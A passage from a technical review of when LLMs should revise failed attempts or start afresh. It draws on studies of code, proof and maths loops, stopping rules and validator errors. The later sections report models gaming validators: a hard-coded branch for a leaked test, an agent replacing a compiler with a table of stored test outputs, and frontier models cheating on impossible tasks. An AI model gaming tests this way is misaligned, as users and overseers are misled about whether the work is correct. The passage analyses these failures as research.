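Deleting the failed step made repetition much worse because it restored the earlier prompt, and at temperature zero the model then made the same mistake again. A system that must run at temperature zero has to change the prompt in some other way, such as by adding a short note that an attempt failed.

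Less repetition did not lead to more solved tasks. Blocking repeated calls cut them by three quarters, but the success rate stayed at 42%, probably because a model this small often could not find a correct call. The instruction not to repeat failed calls raised the success rate without clearly reducing repetition, and Gumaan has no explanation for that. The study used only one model and 24 tasks, so the differences in success rate are weak evidence.

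### Weighing information against variety

A failed attempt and its diagnostic can tell the model something new, and they can also narrow what it writes next. Exact copies give a rough measure of how much information is needed to make up for the narrowing. Suppose a share c of revisions are exact copies of a rejected answer and the rest succeed with probability r. The average revision then succeeds with probability (1 − c) × r. To match a fresh attempt that succeeds with probability p, the revisions that are not copies need

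r = p / (1 − c)

In Li and Li's first experiment, Qwen's fresh attempts succeeded 16.5% of the time. When the prompt included its failed proof and the right error, 11.4% of its revisions were copies of that proof, so the others had to succeed 18.6% of the time to match fresh attempts. They succeeded about 17.9% of the time. DeepSeek-Prover's fresh attempts succeeded 15.5% of the time, but 53.8% of its revisions were copies, so the others had to succeed 33.6% of the time. They succeeded about 10.7% of the time. Without counting the longer prompt, the information in the error nearly made up for the lost variety in Qwen's revisions but fell far short for DeepSeek-Prover.

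Revision should work better than starting over when fresh attempts keep missing the same fact and the feedback supplies it, as may have happened with the input format in Arimbur's LiveCodeBench test. The outdated Lean syntax is a weaker case because Qwen often used the new syntax when it started over, so it already had the information in the error message.

Revision should also work better than a fresh attempt when the failed attempt is worth keeping. A nearly finished proof, or a large code change with one failing test, would take a lot of work to reproduce, so the model should stay close to it. This fits Baba and colleagues' finding that revision helped only after many fresh attempts had produced a good draft.

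Fresh attempts should work better than revision when the answer is short and the approach is wrong, because the failed program in the prompt makes the model more likely to repeat that approach. They also have an advantage when the model is too weak to act on the diagnostic.

Showing the model the diagnostic without its failed attempt has given disappointing results so far, though it seems like a way to combine useful feedback with the variety of fresh attempts. In the 64-attempt runs, loops that kept only the errors did about as well as the same number of fresh attempts but used more tokens. In İşcan's experiment, showing the failing tests without the program led to 15 solved pairs, compared with 26 for fresh attempts. Starting from several different attempts and revising each one once, as Olausson and colleagues recommend, keeps more variety and still uses the diagnostics.

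### Evidence from stronger models

Most of the controlled studies use small or mid-sized models. Gumaan's had at most 1.7 billion parameters, Verma's and İşcan's had at most 7 billion, and the larger of Li and Li's two models had 27 billion. The strongest models tested were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, in work finished before September 2025. The models that people use for serious programming and mathematics in late 2026 are far more capable.

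The trend with size suggests that seeing a failed attempt should hurt larger models less. In *Seq@K*, a bare failure notice raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score well above that of fresh attempts, whereas in Verma's experiment the same kind of notice lowered the scores of small models. Anchoring may therefore help once a model can find the fault in its own program, but results from one strong model on two benchmarks are not enough to establish this.

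Requena and colleagues also saw large gains from revision in formal proof with Claude models. Li and Li point out that both results can be right, because Requena's agent had library search and a managed memory, while their own models saw raw failed attempts. The agent's short notes worked better than its latest attempt alone, which suggests that a strong model still benefits from a record of its failures if the record is short and describes what went wrong.

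## Where further rounds stop paying, and when to start afresh

Most revision loops improve a lot in the first round or two and then hardly at all, as Arimbur's tests showed. In *The Debugging Decay Index* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2025), a debugger had up to 20 attempts per problem on HumanEval, and the last 15 together added 2.4%.

The success rate among unsolved problems is more informative than the running total. Adnan, Xu and Kuhn (2025), in *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation*, divided the number of problems solved in each round by the number still unsolved when the round began. This rate fell almost exponentially for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. GPT-4 gained almost nothing from about the third attempt on, while the small Qwen model was still fixing programs at the fifth. Adnan and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 fixes what it can early, which leaves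 fewer problems within its reach. An early plateau can therefore be a sign of a strong model.

A few loops keep improving for longer. OProver, whose developers trained it to use Lean's errors, did best with 8 or 16 rounds.

### The 4/δ bound

Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, offer a mathematical model that predicts steady progress instead. In their loop, a language model produces a formally verified program in four stages: it writes the code, gets it to compile, finds loop invariants (statements that stay true on every pass through a loop), and gets a solver to confirm that the program is correct. Each round completes the current stage with probability δ, and otherwise the language model tries that stage again. One stage takes 1/δ rounds on average, so all four take 4/δ, which is 8 rounds for δ = 0.5 and about 13 for δ = 0.3. As long as δ is above zero, the loop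 eventually finishes with probability 1.

The supporting experiment simulated 90,000 runs without a language model, drawing random numbers from the distribution that the theorem assumes. All the runs finished, in an average of very nearly 4/δ rounds. This confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test how real loops behave.

The assumption that δ is constant fails because problems differ in difficulty, and δ is zero or close to it on a problem the model cannot solve. Suppose δ is 0.5 on half of the problems and 0.02 on the other half. The average δ is 0.26, so 4/δ predicts about 15 rounds. The true average is 104, because the easy problems need 8 rounds each and the hard ones need 200. Dantas and colleagues take their typical values of δ from published first-attempt success rates, which are averages of this kind. δ can also fall from round to round on a single problem, as the prompt fills with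 failed attempts that the model tends to copy. Dantas and colleagues list the constant δ as a threat to validity and suggest clearing the prompt when the recent success rate drops below 0.3.

The paper's formula for setting time limits is unsafe even if δ never changes. It bounds the chance that a loop is still running after k rounds by a constant times (1 − δ)^k, but this omits the many orders in which one, two or three completed stages can fall among the k rounds. For δ = 0.5 and ten rounds, the formula gives less than 1%, while the real figure under the paper's assumptions is 176/1,024, or about 17%.

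### The Debugging Decay Index

Adnan and Kuhn build the falling success rate into their model. They ran 18 models on HumanEval, with one first attempt and up to five repairs per problem, and fitted the curve

E(t) = E₀ × e^(−λt)

Here E(t) is the share of the remaining problems that attempt t solves, E₀ is the success rate of the first attempt, and λ is how fast that share declines. The curve fitted 13 models very well, one fairly well and three poorly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved everything within about two attempts, so there were too few points to fit.

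To find a stopping point, the user chooses a tolerated loss θ, such as 50% or 80% of the initial rate, and computes

t_θ = ln(100 / (100 − θ)) / λ

rounded up to a whole number. For Llama 3.1 8B, λ is 1.11. A loss of 50% then gives 0.69/1.11 = 0.62, so the loop should stop after one repair, and a loss of 80% gives 1.44, so it should stop after two. Qwen2.5-Coder has a λ of 0.46 and gets two repairs and four.

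The good fit is weaker evidence than it seems that debugging becomes less effective with each round. Fresh attempts produce the same curve, because the easy problems drop out first. In the earlier example with equal numbers of easy and hard problems, the success rate of fresh attempts fell from 26% to 18%, 12% and 8%. An exponential with λ of about 0.4 fits those numbers closely, even though the model was never shown an earlier failure. The curve also mixes two activities, since E₀ measures how often a model writes a correct program from scratch and all later points measure repair.

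This affects how λ ranks models. Phi-4-reasoning gained 22 percentage points from repair and the ordinary Phi-4 gained 10, and Adnan and Kuhn conclude that the reasoning model is much better at correcting its errors. But the reasoning model started with far more errors. It repaired 36 of its 67 failed programs (54%), while Phi-4 repaired 16 of 27 (59%).

#### Restarting at the computed point

The more useful experiment tested restarting the loop at t_θ. The script deleted the conversation and gave the model only the original problem. Every run had six attempts in total, with or without a restart. The table shows the percentage of HumanEval problems solved.

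| Model | Repairs before restart (θ = 50 / θ = 80) | No restart | Restart at θ = 50 | Restart at θ = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Instruct | 2 / 4 | 54.3 | 62.8 | 57.3 |
| CodeGemma 7B | 1 / 2 | 66.5 | 72.0 | 70.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 / 2 | 72.6 | 82.3 | 81.7 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 1 / 2 | 82.3 | 86.6 | 85.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 1 / 2 | 84.1 | 92.1 | 90.2 |
| Codestral 22B | 3 / 5 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 91.5 |
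| Phi-4 14B | 1 / 3 | 93.3 | 93.9 | 96.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 2 / 4 | 94.2 | 95.1 | 94.5 |
| Devstral 24B | 2 / 3 | 94.5 | 93.9 | 95.1 |

Restarting raised the average score by 4.0 points at the earlier stopping point and 3.5 at the later one. The five models that solved fewer than 85% without restarts gained 3 to 10 points, and the other four changed by −0.6 to +3.0. Restarting did not increase token use. DeepSeek-Coder-V2, for example, used about 89,000 tokens with restarts and 108,000 without.

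The comparison between the restarted and unbroken loops is fair, since both had the same number of attempts and roughly equal tokens. But the restart may have worked simply by adding another fresh attempt. Adnan and Kuhn did not run six fresh attempts, and the models that gained most restarted after only one or two repairs. Arimbur's five fresh samples from Llama 3.1 8B solved 79.9% of the same benchmark, not far from Adnan and Kuhn's 82.3% with six attempts, although the two setups differ.

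The formula also leaves out the break-even rule, which compares a repair with a fresh attempt. Another repair is still worth trying after the repair rate has fallen by 80% if a fresh attempt has become even less likely to succeed.

### When a revision changes nothing

Sometimes a loop stalls because the model returns the answer it was given. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin et al., 2026) uses this as a stopping rule for mathematics questions. The revision prompt contains the question, the current solution and an instruction to correct any errors or else copy the solution exactly. It includes no round number or history, and the model runs at temperature zero, so a given solution always leads to the same revision. Once the model returns a solution unchanged, it would do so in every later round, which makes that solution a *fixed point* of the revision.

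Their method starts by sampling four solutions at temperature 0.7 and revises each until it reaches a fixed point. That solution's final answer then counts as one vote, and a new sample takes its place. When the compute budget runs out, the most common answer wins. A technique called replay decoding speeds up the check for a fixed point by using the old solution as a guess at the new one. The model confirms up to 32 tokens of the guess in a single pass instead of writing them one by one, so confirming a 512-token solution takes 17 sequential passes instead of 513. This reduces waiting time but leaves the total computation almost the same.

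The method has no outside validator, so the model never learns whether a solution is right, and a wrong solution can be a fixed point as easily as a correct one. The experiment therefore measures how quickly a model runs out of changes to make on its own. It cannot show how soon a loop with test results or proof errors would stop improving.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, 49% of first revisions left the solution unchanged, and the final answer rarely changed after four revisions. Revision raised the accuracy of individual solutions by 0.5 to 2.4 points, while using the freed compute for new samples added 3.0 to 6.0 points.

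Bilal and colleagues compared the method with plain majority voting, which uses the whole budget on fresh samples. They counted every arithmetic operation, including those for reading prompts. They also tried two simpler stopping rules. The table shows accuracy in percent at the largest budget.

| Benchmark | Stop at a fixed point | Stop when the answer stays the same | Stop after one revision | Majority vote, no revision |
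|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 84.0 | 84.6 | 84.4 | 84.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 71.5 | 71.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 18.7 | 17.3 | 17.3 | 18.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 47.6 | 49.9 | 48.2 | 49.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.0 | 22.0 | 21.3 | 25.3 |

The fixed-point rule matched majority voting within noise on the first three benchmarks and lost on the last two. It collected about 16 votes per MATH500 question, against about 97 for plain voting, so each revised solution was a better vote than a fresh one but took about six times as much compute. On OlympiadBench, stopping when the answer stayed the same scored 2.2 points higher than waiting for the whole text to settle (95% interval 0.3 to 4.2). The method's advantage is speed. On a subset of MATH500, it took a median of 78.5 seconds per question, against 176.5 for plain voting, at the same accuracy and on the same hardware.

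The simpler rules can select a wrong answer. In one logged problem, the task was to name the curve (x/2 − 3)² + y² = 10, which is an ellipse. The sampled solution gave the answer "circle", as did its first two revisions, even though they rewrote most of the working. The third revision changed the answer to "ellipse", and the fourth copied the third exactly. A rule that stops when the answer stays the same would have kept "circle". Plain voting also gave the wrong answer, with 34 votes for the circle and 27 for the ellipse.

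Whether revision helped depended on how many more answers it corrected than spoiled. Where it spoiled more than it corrected, plain voting beat it by 8.7 points on average. This was common on LiveBench, a set of logic and spatial puzzles, where voting won by as much as 20.4 points. Two large wins for revision, with a Gemma model, came from formatting, since only 37% to 41% of the first solutions put their answer in the required box and nearly all the revised ones did.

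A loop with a validator can also check for exact repeats. If the model runs at temperature zero and the prompt holds only the task, the latest attempt and its diagnostic, a repeated attempt gets the same diagnostic, which produces the same prompt and the same next answer, so the loop goes on repeating itself forever. Comparing two pieces of text takes almost no compute, so there is no reason to let such a loop continue. At higher temperatures, a repeat only suggests that the loop may be stuck.

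### Splitting the budget by difficulty

The idea that the best mix of revisions and fresh attempts depends on the problem goes back to *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024). They had a PaLM 2 model generate up to 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. The model produced these answers as one long chain of revisions, as separate attempts, or as several shorter chains. A verifier trained to predict whether an answer is right then chose the final one.

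Snell and colleagues sorted the questions into five levels by how often the model answered them correctly in 2,048 samples. With a budget of 128 answers, a single chain of revisions was best on the easy questions, and a mixture of separate attempts and revisions was best on the hard ones. They explain that a first answer to an easy question is usually on the right track and needs refining, while a hard question may need a different approach. With the best mixture for each level, about 64 answers matched the accuracy of 256 separate attempts.

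That fourfold saving does not count the 2,048 samples per question used to estimate difficulty. The setting also differs from a loop around a frozen model. Snell and colleagues trained their model to revise because prompting alone did not work, and their verifier could be wrong. The revision model turned about 38% of correct answers back into wrong ones, so the system had to pick the best answer in each chain instead of the last.

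OProver's results fit the pattern, since long runs were best on the easier benchmarks and shorter ones on PutnamBench. But a problem's difficulty is rarely clear in advance, so a system has to estimate it from how the attempts are going.

### How much depends on the starting attempt

Liu, Yu and He (2026), in *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving*, measured how much the outcome depends on the first draft. They took ten wrong proofs of one theorem and revised each in five separate runs of up to 32 rounds, with Lean's errors as feedback. Four usually became correct within a few rounds, while two others rarely did. Across nine theorems, the number of rounds to success varied more between starting proofs (a standard deviation of 3.4 rounds) than between repeated runs from the same proof (2.4).

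Revision can plateau simply because some failed attempts are harder to repair than others. Suppose a fresh attempt solves a problem 10% of the time. Of the failed attempts, 40% are repairable, and each revision of them succeeds 35% of the time. The other 60% are stuck, and each revision of them succeeds 2% of the time. Even though these rates stay fixed, the average success rate falls from 15% on the first revision to 12%, 9% and 7% on the next three, because a growing share of the remaining attempts are stuck. If a fresh attempt uses 1 unit of compute and a revision uses 1.3, a budget of 23 units gives the following results.

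| Use of the budget | Chance of success (%) |
|---|---|
| 23 fresh attempts | 91 |
| 10 starts with one revision each | 93 |
| 6 starts with two revisions each, and one more fresh attempt | 92 |
| One start with 16 revisions, and one more fresh attempt | 65 |

The first three rows have similar success rates, and the long chain does much worse because more than half the time it is stuck from the beginning. This agrees with Olausson and colleagues' repair trees, where many starts with one repair each did best. If the system could tell stuck attempts from repairable ones, drop the stuck ones at once and keep revising the rest, its chance of success would pass 99%. A policy needs some such signal to do much better than one repair per start.

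### Keeping the best attempt and restarting on stagnation

Liu and colleagues built their prover around a signal of this kind. GPT-5-mini and the Lean specialist DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B each write a proof. If both fail, GPT-5-mini compares the proofs and their errors and chooses the more promising one for the system to revise. After each failed revision, GPT-5-mini decides whether the new version is better than the current best. If it is not, the system discards it and revises the current best again. After a set number of rejections in a row, both models write new proofs from scratch.

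The tests used theorems from seven real Lean projects, where a proof often depends on definitions elsewhere in the project. Without its automatic tactics, which close easy goals without calling a model, the system proved 60.7% of the theorems with an average of 20.7 model calls. Thirty-two fresh attempts proved 49.8% with GPT-5-mini and 51.7% with DeepSeek-Prover. The full system cost $1.96, compared with $2.43 for the 32 GPT-5-mini attempts.

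Part of that gain comes from using two models, since splitting fresh attempts between them already beat using either model alone. On the hardest projects, though, the mixed fresh attempts levelled off (at 50% on one project after about 16 calls), while the full system kept improving.

The evidence for each separate rule is weaker. Even in successful runs, the judge rejected about half of all revisions, so always revising the newest version would often have meant continuing from a worse one. But when Liu and colleagues replaced the judge with a random choice, the score fell only from 59.3% to 57.2%, at about the same cost. Only 1.5% of the solved theorems got their proof directly from a restart, although a restart can also supply the draft that later revision completes. They also varied the restart rule's patience on one set of theorems. The score was 48% when the system restarted after a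 twelfth of its rounds, 60% after a quarter, 54% after a third and 60% after half. Scores there move in steps of two points, so most of those differences amount to a few theorems. Very early restarts look harmful, but the other differences are noise.

They also built an agent in which GPT-5-mini chose at every step whether to write a new proof or revise an old one. The agent did worse than the fixed schedule on all seven projects.

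### A simple policy, with an example

The following policy combines these rules and needs no judge. It assumes the validator returns both a verdict and a score, such as the number of tests passed.

```
input: task x, model M, validator V, budget B, patience N

while B can pay for a fresh attempt:
    best = fresh attempt by M on x
    if V accepts best: return best
    stalls = 0
    while stalls < N and B can pay for a revision:
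        new = M revises best, given best's diagnostic
        if V accepts new: return new
        if score(new) > score(best):
            best = new
            stalls = 0
        else:
            stalls = stalls + 1
report failure
```

With N = 0, the policy makes only fresh attempts, and with a very large N it becomes one long chain that always revises its best version. On a restart, the model is given only the task, to avoid anchoring on earlier attempts.

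Suppose the task has ten tests, the budget is 10 units, a fresh attempt uses 1 unit, a revision uses 1.3, and N = 2.

| Step | Attempt | Tests passed | Decision | Units spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fresh program A | 4 | Keep A | 1.0 |
| 2 | Revision of A | 6 | Better, keep it | 2.3 |
| 3 | Revision of the 6-test version | 6 | No better, first stall | 3.6 |
| 4 | Revision of the 6-test version | 5 | Worse, second stall, restart | 4.9 |
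| 5 | Fresh program B | 7 | Keep B | 5.9 |
| 6 | Revision of B | 9 | Better, keep it | 7.2 |
| 7 | Revision of the 9-test version | 10 | Accepted | 8.5 |

An ordinary loop would have kept revising the 5-test program after step 4. With the same 10 units, it could have made at most three more revisions and would not have produced program B.

The policy's weak point is its score. A program with a much too slow algorithm can pass nine small tests and fail the one large one, and the policy would keep it. Counting Lean errors has a similar fault, as Baba and colleagues acknowledge. When the validator only accepts or rejects, the inner loop has no scores to compare, so a fixed limit of one or two revisions per start is safer.

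### Small teams in parallel

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of how to divide a budget. It gave agents running the open model Qwen3.8-27B up to 12 hours on each of 12 tasks with graded scores, including writing fast GPU programs, formalising a proof and exploiting a browser flaw. Each agent could call a scoring program and improve its submission throughout, so even a single agent ran a long revision loop.

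On a task of classifying the nodes of a network, a single agent's average score rose only slightly with more time, from 52.0 after 6 hours to 52.7 after 12. Two agents that shared their findings for 6 hours used as many agent-hours as the 12-hour run, and scored 5.4 points more than the single agent did in 6 hours.

Wang and colleagues then compared three ways to use 100 agents: 100 working alone, one team of 100, and ten separate teams of ten. Members of a team shared a forum where they posted what they had tried and how it scored, and nobody assigned the work. Each setup's score was that of its best submission. The ten teams beat the 100 lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. They also beat the single team of 100 on all four tasks where it was tested, by 8% to 30%.

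Their explanation treats the score of one run as a draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected best of N runs is then

μ + σ × a_N

where a_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for 100. On the network task, a lone agent had a mean of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8, so the formula predicts 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 = 81.7 for the best of 100. A team of ten had a mean of 79.0 and a standard deviation of 8.5, which gives 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 = 92.1 for the best of ten. Going from ten draws to 100 adds less than one standard deviation, and the team's mean is more than two standard deviations higher. One team of 100 is a single draw and gains nothing from luck, however much its results vary.

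The formula applies to any choice between improving each run and making more runs, including how many rounds to revise on tasks with partial credit. It predicted the better method on 9 of the 12 tasks but did badly where many runs failed outright or reached the maximum score. Using it takes only a few trial runs of each method to estimate their means and standard deviations.

Each task had only 10 or 11 team runs, so the score for "the best of ten teams" is close to a single observation per task. The teams of 64 and 100 agents had between one and five runs each, and their forum listed only new and unread posts, which may have lowered their scores. With the stronger model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams helped much less on tasks that a single agent could already do well. When one agent acted as manager and the others reported only to it, the teams scored below single agents on all three tasks tested.

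## When the validator is wrong or incomplete

Every loop described so far stops at the first answer that the validator accepts, so a validator that accepts some wrong answers will make the loop return some of them. Suppose an attempt is correct with probability p, a wrong answer passes with probability f (the rate of *false acceptance*), and a correct answer always passes. The first accepted answer is then correct with probability

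p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. A larger budget makes the loop more likely to accept an answer, but the accepted answer is no more likely to be right. The table shows the results when 5% of wrong answers pass.

| Chance that one attempt is correct | Accepted answers that are correct (%) | Solved in 10 attempts (%) | Solved in 50 attempts (%) | Solved in 50 attempts with a sound validator (%) |
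|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 90 | 88 | 90 | over 99 |
| 0.05 | 51 | 33 | 51 | 92 |

On the harder problem, a loop with 50 attempts almost always returns an answer, and nearly half of those answers are wrong.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves a more general formula that also covers validators that reject correct answers. If a correct answer passes with probability t, the ceiling is tp / (tp + (1 − p)f). At p = 0.3 and f = 0.05, a validator that rejects half of the correct answers lowers the ceiling from 90% to 81%, because wrong answers get more chances to pass first. When f is zero, rejecting correct answers only means that more fresh attempts are needed.

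The harder problems that remain after several attempts also have lower ceilings. If the validator passes 5% of wrong answers in the earlier mix of easy problems (p = 0.5) and hard ones (p = 0.02), 12% of the answers accepted on the first attempt are wrong. That share rises to 38% on the fourth attempt, although f has not changed.

### Weak tests and repeated sampling

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect with fresh attempts. They drew at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem from each model, used the benchmark's original tests as the validator, and graded the accepted programs with the much larger test sets of HumanEval+. More of the weaker models' accepted programs were wrong. For many of these models, accepted programs were correct less often than a single program from GPT-4o, so no number of attempts would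 have let them match it.

When they assumed that a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that test, even with no penalty for computation. The formula explains why. With f = 0.05, an attempt does more good than harm only if p > 4 × (1 − p) × 0.05, or p above about 17%. In the mix of easy and hard problems, the second attempt succeeds on 18% of the remaining problems and the third on 12%, so the loop should stop after two.

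Stroebl and colleagues read ten of the wrong programs that had passed. One was supposed to keep only the positive numbers in a list but also turned decimals into whole numbers, and the original tests contained no decimals. Others failed on empty lists or ran too slowly on large inputs. Much of the effect came from a minority of problems with poor tests.

Iyengar finds that stronger models' wrong programs are more likely to pass the tests. On HumanEval+, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. This is compatible with the finding of Stroebl and colleagues, who measure the share of passing programs that are wrong. A strong model's mistakes are subtler, but it makes fewer of them. If it is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, about 3% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a weak model is right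 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, about 12% of its accepted programs are wrong.

Mathematics has the same problem when a program checks only the final answer. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), models scored higher under automatic grading than under manual grading at every number of samples, and false acceptances were more common on harder benchmarks.

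### How revision can make it worse

A revision prompt often contains the test that the last attempt failed, so the model can pass that test without solving the task. In the `second_largest` example, the diagnostic contained the input [5, 5, 3] and the expected result, 3. This program passes both tests.

```python
def second_largest(numbers):
    if numbers == [5, 5, 3]:
        return 3
    return sorted(numbers)[-2]
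```

A fresh attempt would hardly ever produce this, because its prompt does not contain that input. Most real cases are less blatant, with the model adding a branch for the reported failure and leaving the general fault in place.

Suppose that fresh attempts and revisions both solve a problem 20% of the time, but that wrong answers pass the validator 5% of the time when they are fresh and 15% of the time after revision. The validator then accepts 24% of fresh attempts and 32% of revisions. Revision looks better, but only 63% of its accepted answers are correct, compared with 83% for fresh attempts. A comparison at equal compute therefore has to grade both methods with tests that neither has used. The early experiment on translating C++ to Python did not do this.

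*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect in 449 real bug reports. Such reports rarely come with tests, so one system wrote a patch and another wrote a test from the report. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 of the first patches passed the generated test, but 50 of those (21.8%) failed the project's hidden tests. The other 220 went into a loop of up to 15 rounds, which produced 22 more patches that passed the generated test, 14 of which failed the hidden tests. This raised the share of accepted patches that failed the hidden tests to 25.5%. With GPT-4o, the share rose from 33.0% to 35.9%.

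Those 14 wrong patches out of 22 do not prove that revision raised f. The loop ran only on bugs whose first patch had failed, which are harder on average, and fresh patches accepted for the same bugs might have been wrong just as often. Ahmed and colleagues did not make that comparison.

When Claude received only a pass or fail result, without the test or other debugging information, 8 of its 14 newly accepted patches were wrong, and it fixed six bugs instead of eight. With GPT-4o, hiding this material raised the share of wrong patches from 59% to 69%. The samples are too small to settle whether hiding the test helps, but they give little reason to expect that it will solve the problem.

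#### When the validator rejects correct answers

When a validator rejects a correct answer, independent sampling wastes one attempt, but a revision loop can also replace that answer with a wrong one, as happened when GPT-4 checked its own graph colourings. Ahmed and colleagues' loop with Claude had eight apparent successes, but one of those bugs had already passed the hidden tests before revision. Two other bugs that the first patch had fixed were no longer fixed after revision, so the net gain was five.

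False rejections matter most when few attempts are allowed. Iyengar studied a language model that judged patches for SWE-bench Verified. With one patch per bug, submitting every patch fixed 32.5% of the bugs, while submitting only those the judge rated above 0.5 fixed 25.1%. With a single attempt, a filter can only discard correct patches or keep wrong ones from reaching the user. The best policy used no judge for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

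### Visible and hidden tests in large programs

The gap between visible and hidden tests grows with the size of the program. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests checked each required feature separately, while the hidden tests combined features that the specification already required. For example, the visible tests for a database covered joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test used both in one query.

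Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Under each of three search methods, Claude Code's hidden score was 43 to 48 points below its visible score. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only a fifth of the variation.

Further rounds did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings it widened. One agent, asked to write a C compiler, first produced a real one of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it produced a 2,900-line table that matched the test programs to stored outputs. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search kept it because its visible score was higher. The simple policy in the previous section, which always revises the best-scoring version,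 would have made the same choice.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", but deliberate tricks like the table were rare. More often, the agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the code failed when the features had to work together. One database built this way passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Ordinary mistakes and cheating affect the user in the same way, but they need different remedies.

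*ImpossibleBench* (2025) isolates cheating by changing coding tasks so that no honest solution can pass the tests. Frontier models often passed anyway, and stronger models generally did so more. In *SpecBench*, stronger models had smaller gaps. These results are compatible because a stronger model is better at solving tasks that have a solution and also better at finding a way to cheat when they don't. Retrying an impossible task until something passes therefore encourages cheating.

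Public benchmarks have the same weakness. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) cites an analysis which found that wrong patches that passed the official tests raised reported success rates by 6.2 points on average. Much of the evidence in earlier sections comes from such benchmarks.

### Correct work on the wrong problem

Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as free of false acceptances. This is right for the formal statement the checker receives, but that statement may be a bad translation of the task. Suppose the task is to show that 2n is at most 20 for every whole number n from 3 to 10, and the model reverses both limits, writing n ≤ 3 and n ≥ 10. No number meets both conditions, so the formal statement is trivially true, and the checker can accept a proof of it that doesn't establish the original claim.

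```lean
theorem double_le (n : Nat) (h1 : n < 3) (h2 : 10 < n) :
    2 * n ≤ 20 := by
  omega
```

No number is both below 3 and above 10, so anything follows from these assumptions. The tactic `omega`, which settles simple arithmetic, proves the theorem and would also prove that 2n equals 1. Lean accepts the proof and the loop stops, but the proof doesn't cover the numbers from 3 to 10.

If the system translates the task once, incorrectly, and all its attempts use that translation, every accepted proof has the same flaw. More attempts can't help, whether fresh or revised, unless some of them start with a new translation. A prover can check for contradictory assumptions by trying to prove a falsehood from them, but this wouldn't catch a translation that is consistent and differs in meaning from the original task.

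Solvers have the same limit. If the language model in the workshop example misreads the second product's minimum of 1 hour as 0 and maximises the hours for the first product, the solver returns 4 hours for the first product and 0 for the second with the status "optimal", and the loop stops.

#### Feasible models that make no practical sense

A repair can also satisfy the solver by damaging the model. Relaxing a capacity limit, for example, may remove a conflict but let a factory receive ten times the orders it can process. *OptiRepair* measures how often such repairs happen on supply-chain programs with deliberately inserted errors. An agent first uses the solver's conflict reports to make the program feasible, in up to 20 steps. Then five checks from inventory theory examine the solution:

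- whether stock levels follow the pattern that theory predicts for such a chain
- whether swings in orders grow too much from one stage to the next
- whether the stages nearest the customer hoard stock
- whether the costs match the problem description
- whether order sizes jump about

If a check fails, the agent receives a written description of the violation and has up to three more rounds.

On 284 test problems, GPT-5.2 made 53.5% of the programs feasible, but only 42.2% were both feasible and sensible. A user who relied on the solver's status would have accepted the other 11%. *OptiRepair* reports that, across 22 models, roughly one in four feasible repairs was not sensible. The rate was about 13% for the 19 models that remain after excluding three that mostly failed because they did not follow the required output format.

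The benefit of the extra checks is clearest for one type of inserted error, which gives the stages of the chain implausible storage costs. The program remains feasible, so the solver reports no problem. The cost check identifies the fault, and the best general models then repaired 90% to 100% of these programs. However, someone has to write such checks for each field, and they cover only the faults their author thought of.

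### Loops that rely on imperfect judges

Many tasks have no exact validator, so the loop depends on a score or another model's opinion. *Review, Refine, Repeat* (Chakraborty, Pourreza and colleagues, 2025) compares revision with fresh attempts on such tasks, including turning rough sketches into web pages. Its method shows the model its best and worst answers so far and asks for a better one. The new answer replaces the best one only if it scores higher. The table gives Gemini 1.5 Flash's layout scores, which measure similarity to the correct page.

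| Pages written | Best of the fresh attempts | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.45 | 24.78 |
| 4 | 24.02 | 25.97 |
| 6 | 25.75 | 26.75 |

Revision led at every budget, but its lead shrank from 3.3 points to 1.0. Page count is a fairly good measure of token use here, since each page takes more than 2,000 tokens and the prompt includes only 200 to 300 tokens of each earlier page. Chakraborty and colleagues also ran the test at a temperature of 0.1, where fresh attempts stalled at about 21.9 and revision reached about 26. This shows that revision benefits from more than random variation, but such a low temperature handicaps fresh attempts.

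The validator in these tests was unusually good because it compared each page with the correct one, which no real user would have. When Chakraborty and colleagues made its scores sparser or noisier, revision held up if the change was mild. Its lead over fresh attempts shrank as the scores got worse, and both methods did worse when the degradation was severe. Revision uses the validator both to choose an answer and to decide what the next prompt contains, so a bad validator can hurt it more than it hurts fresh attempts.

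#### Judging drawings

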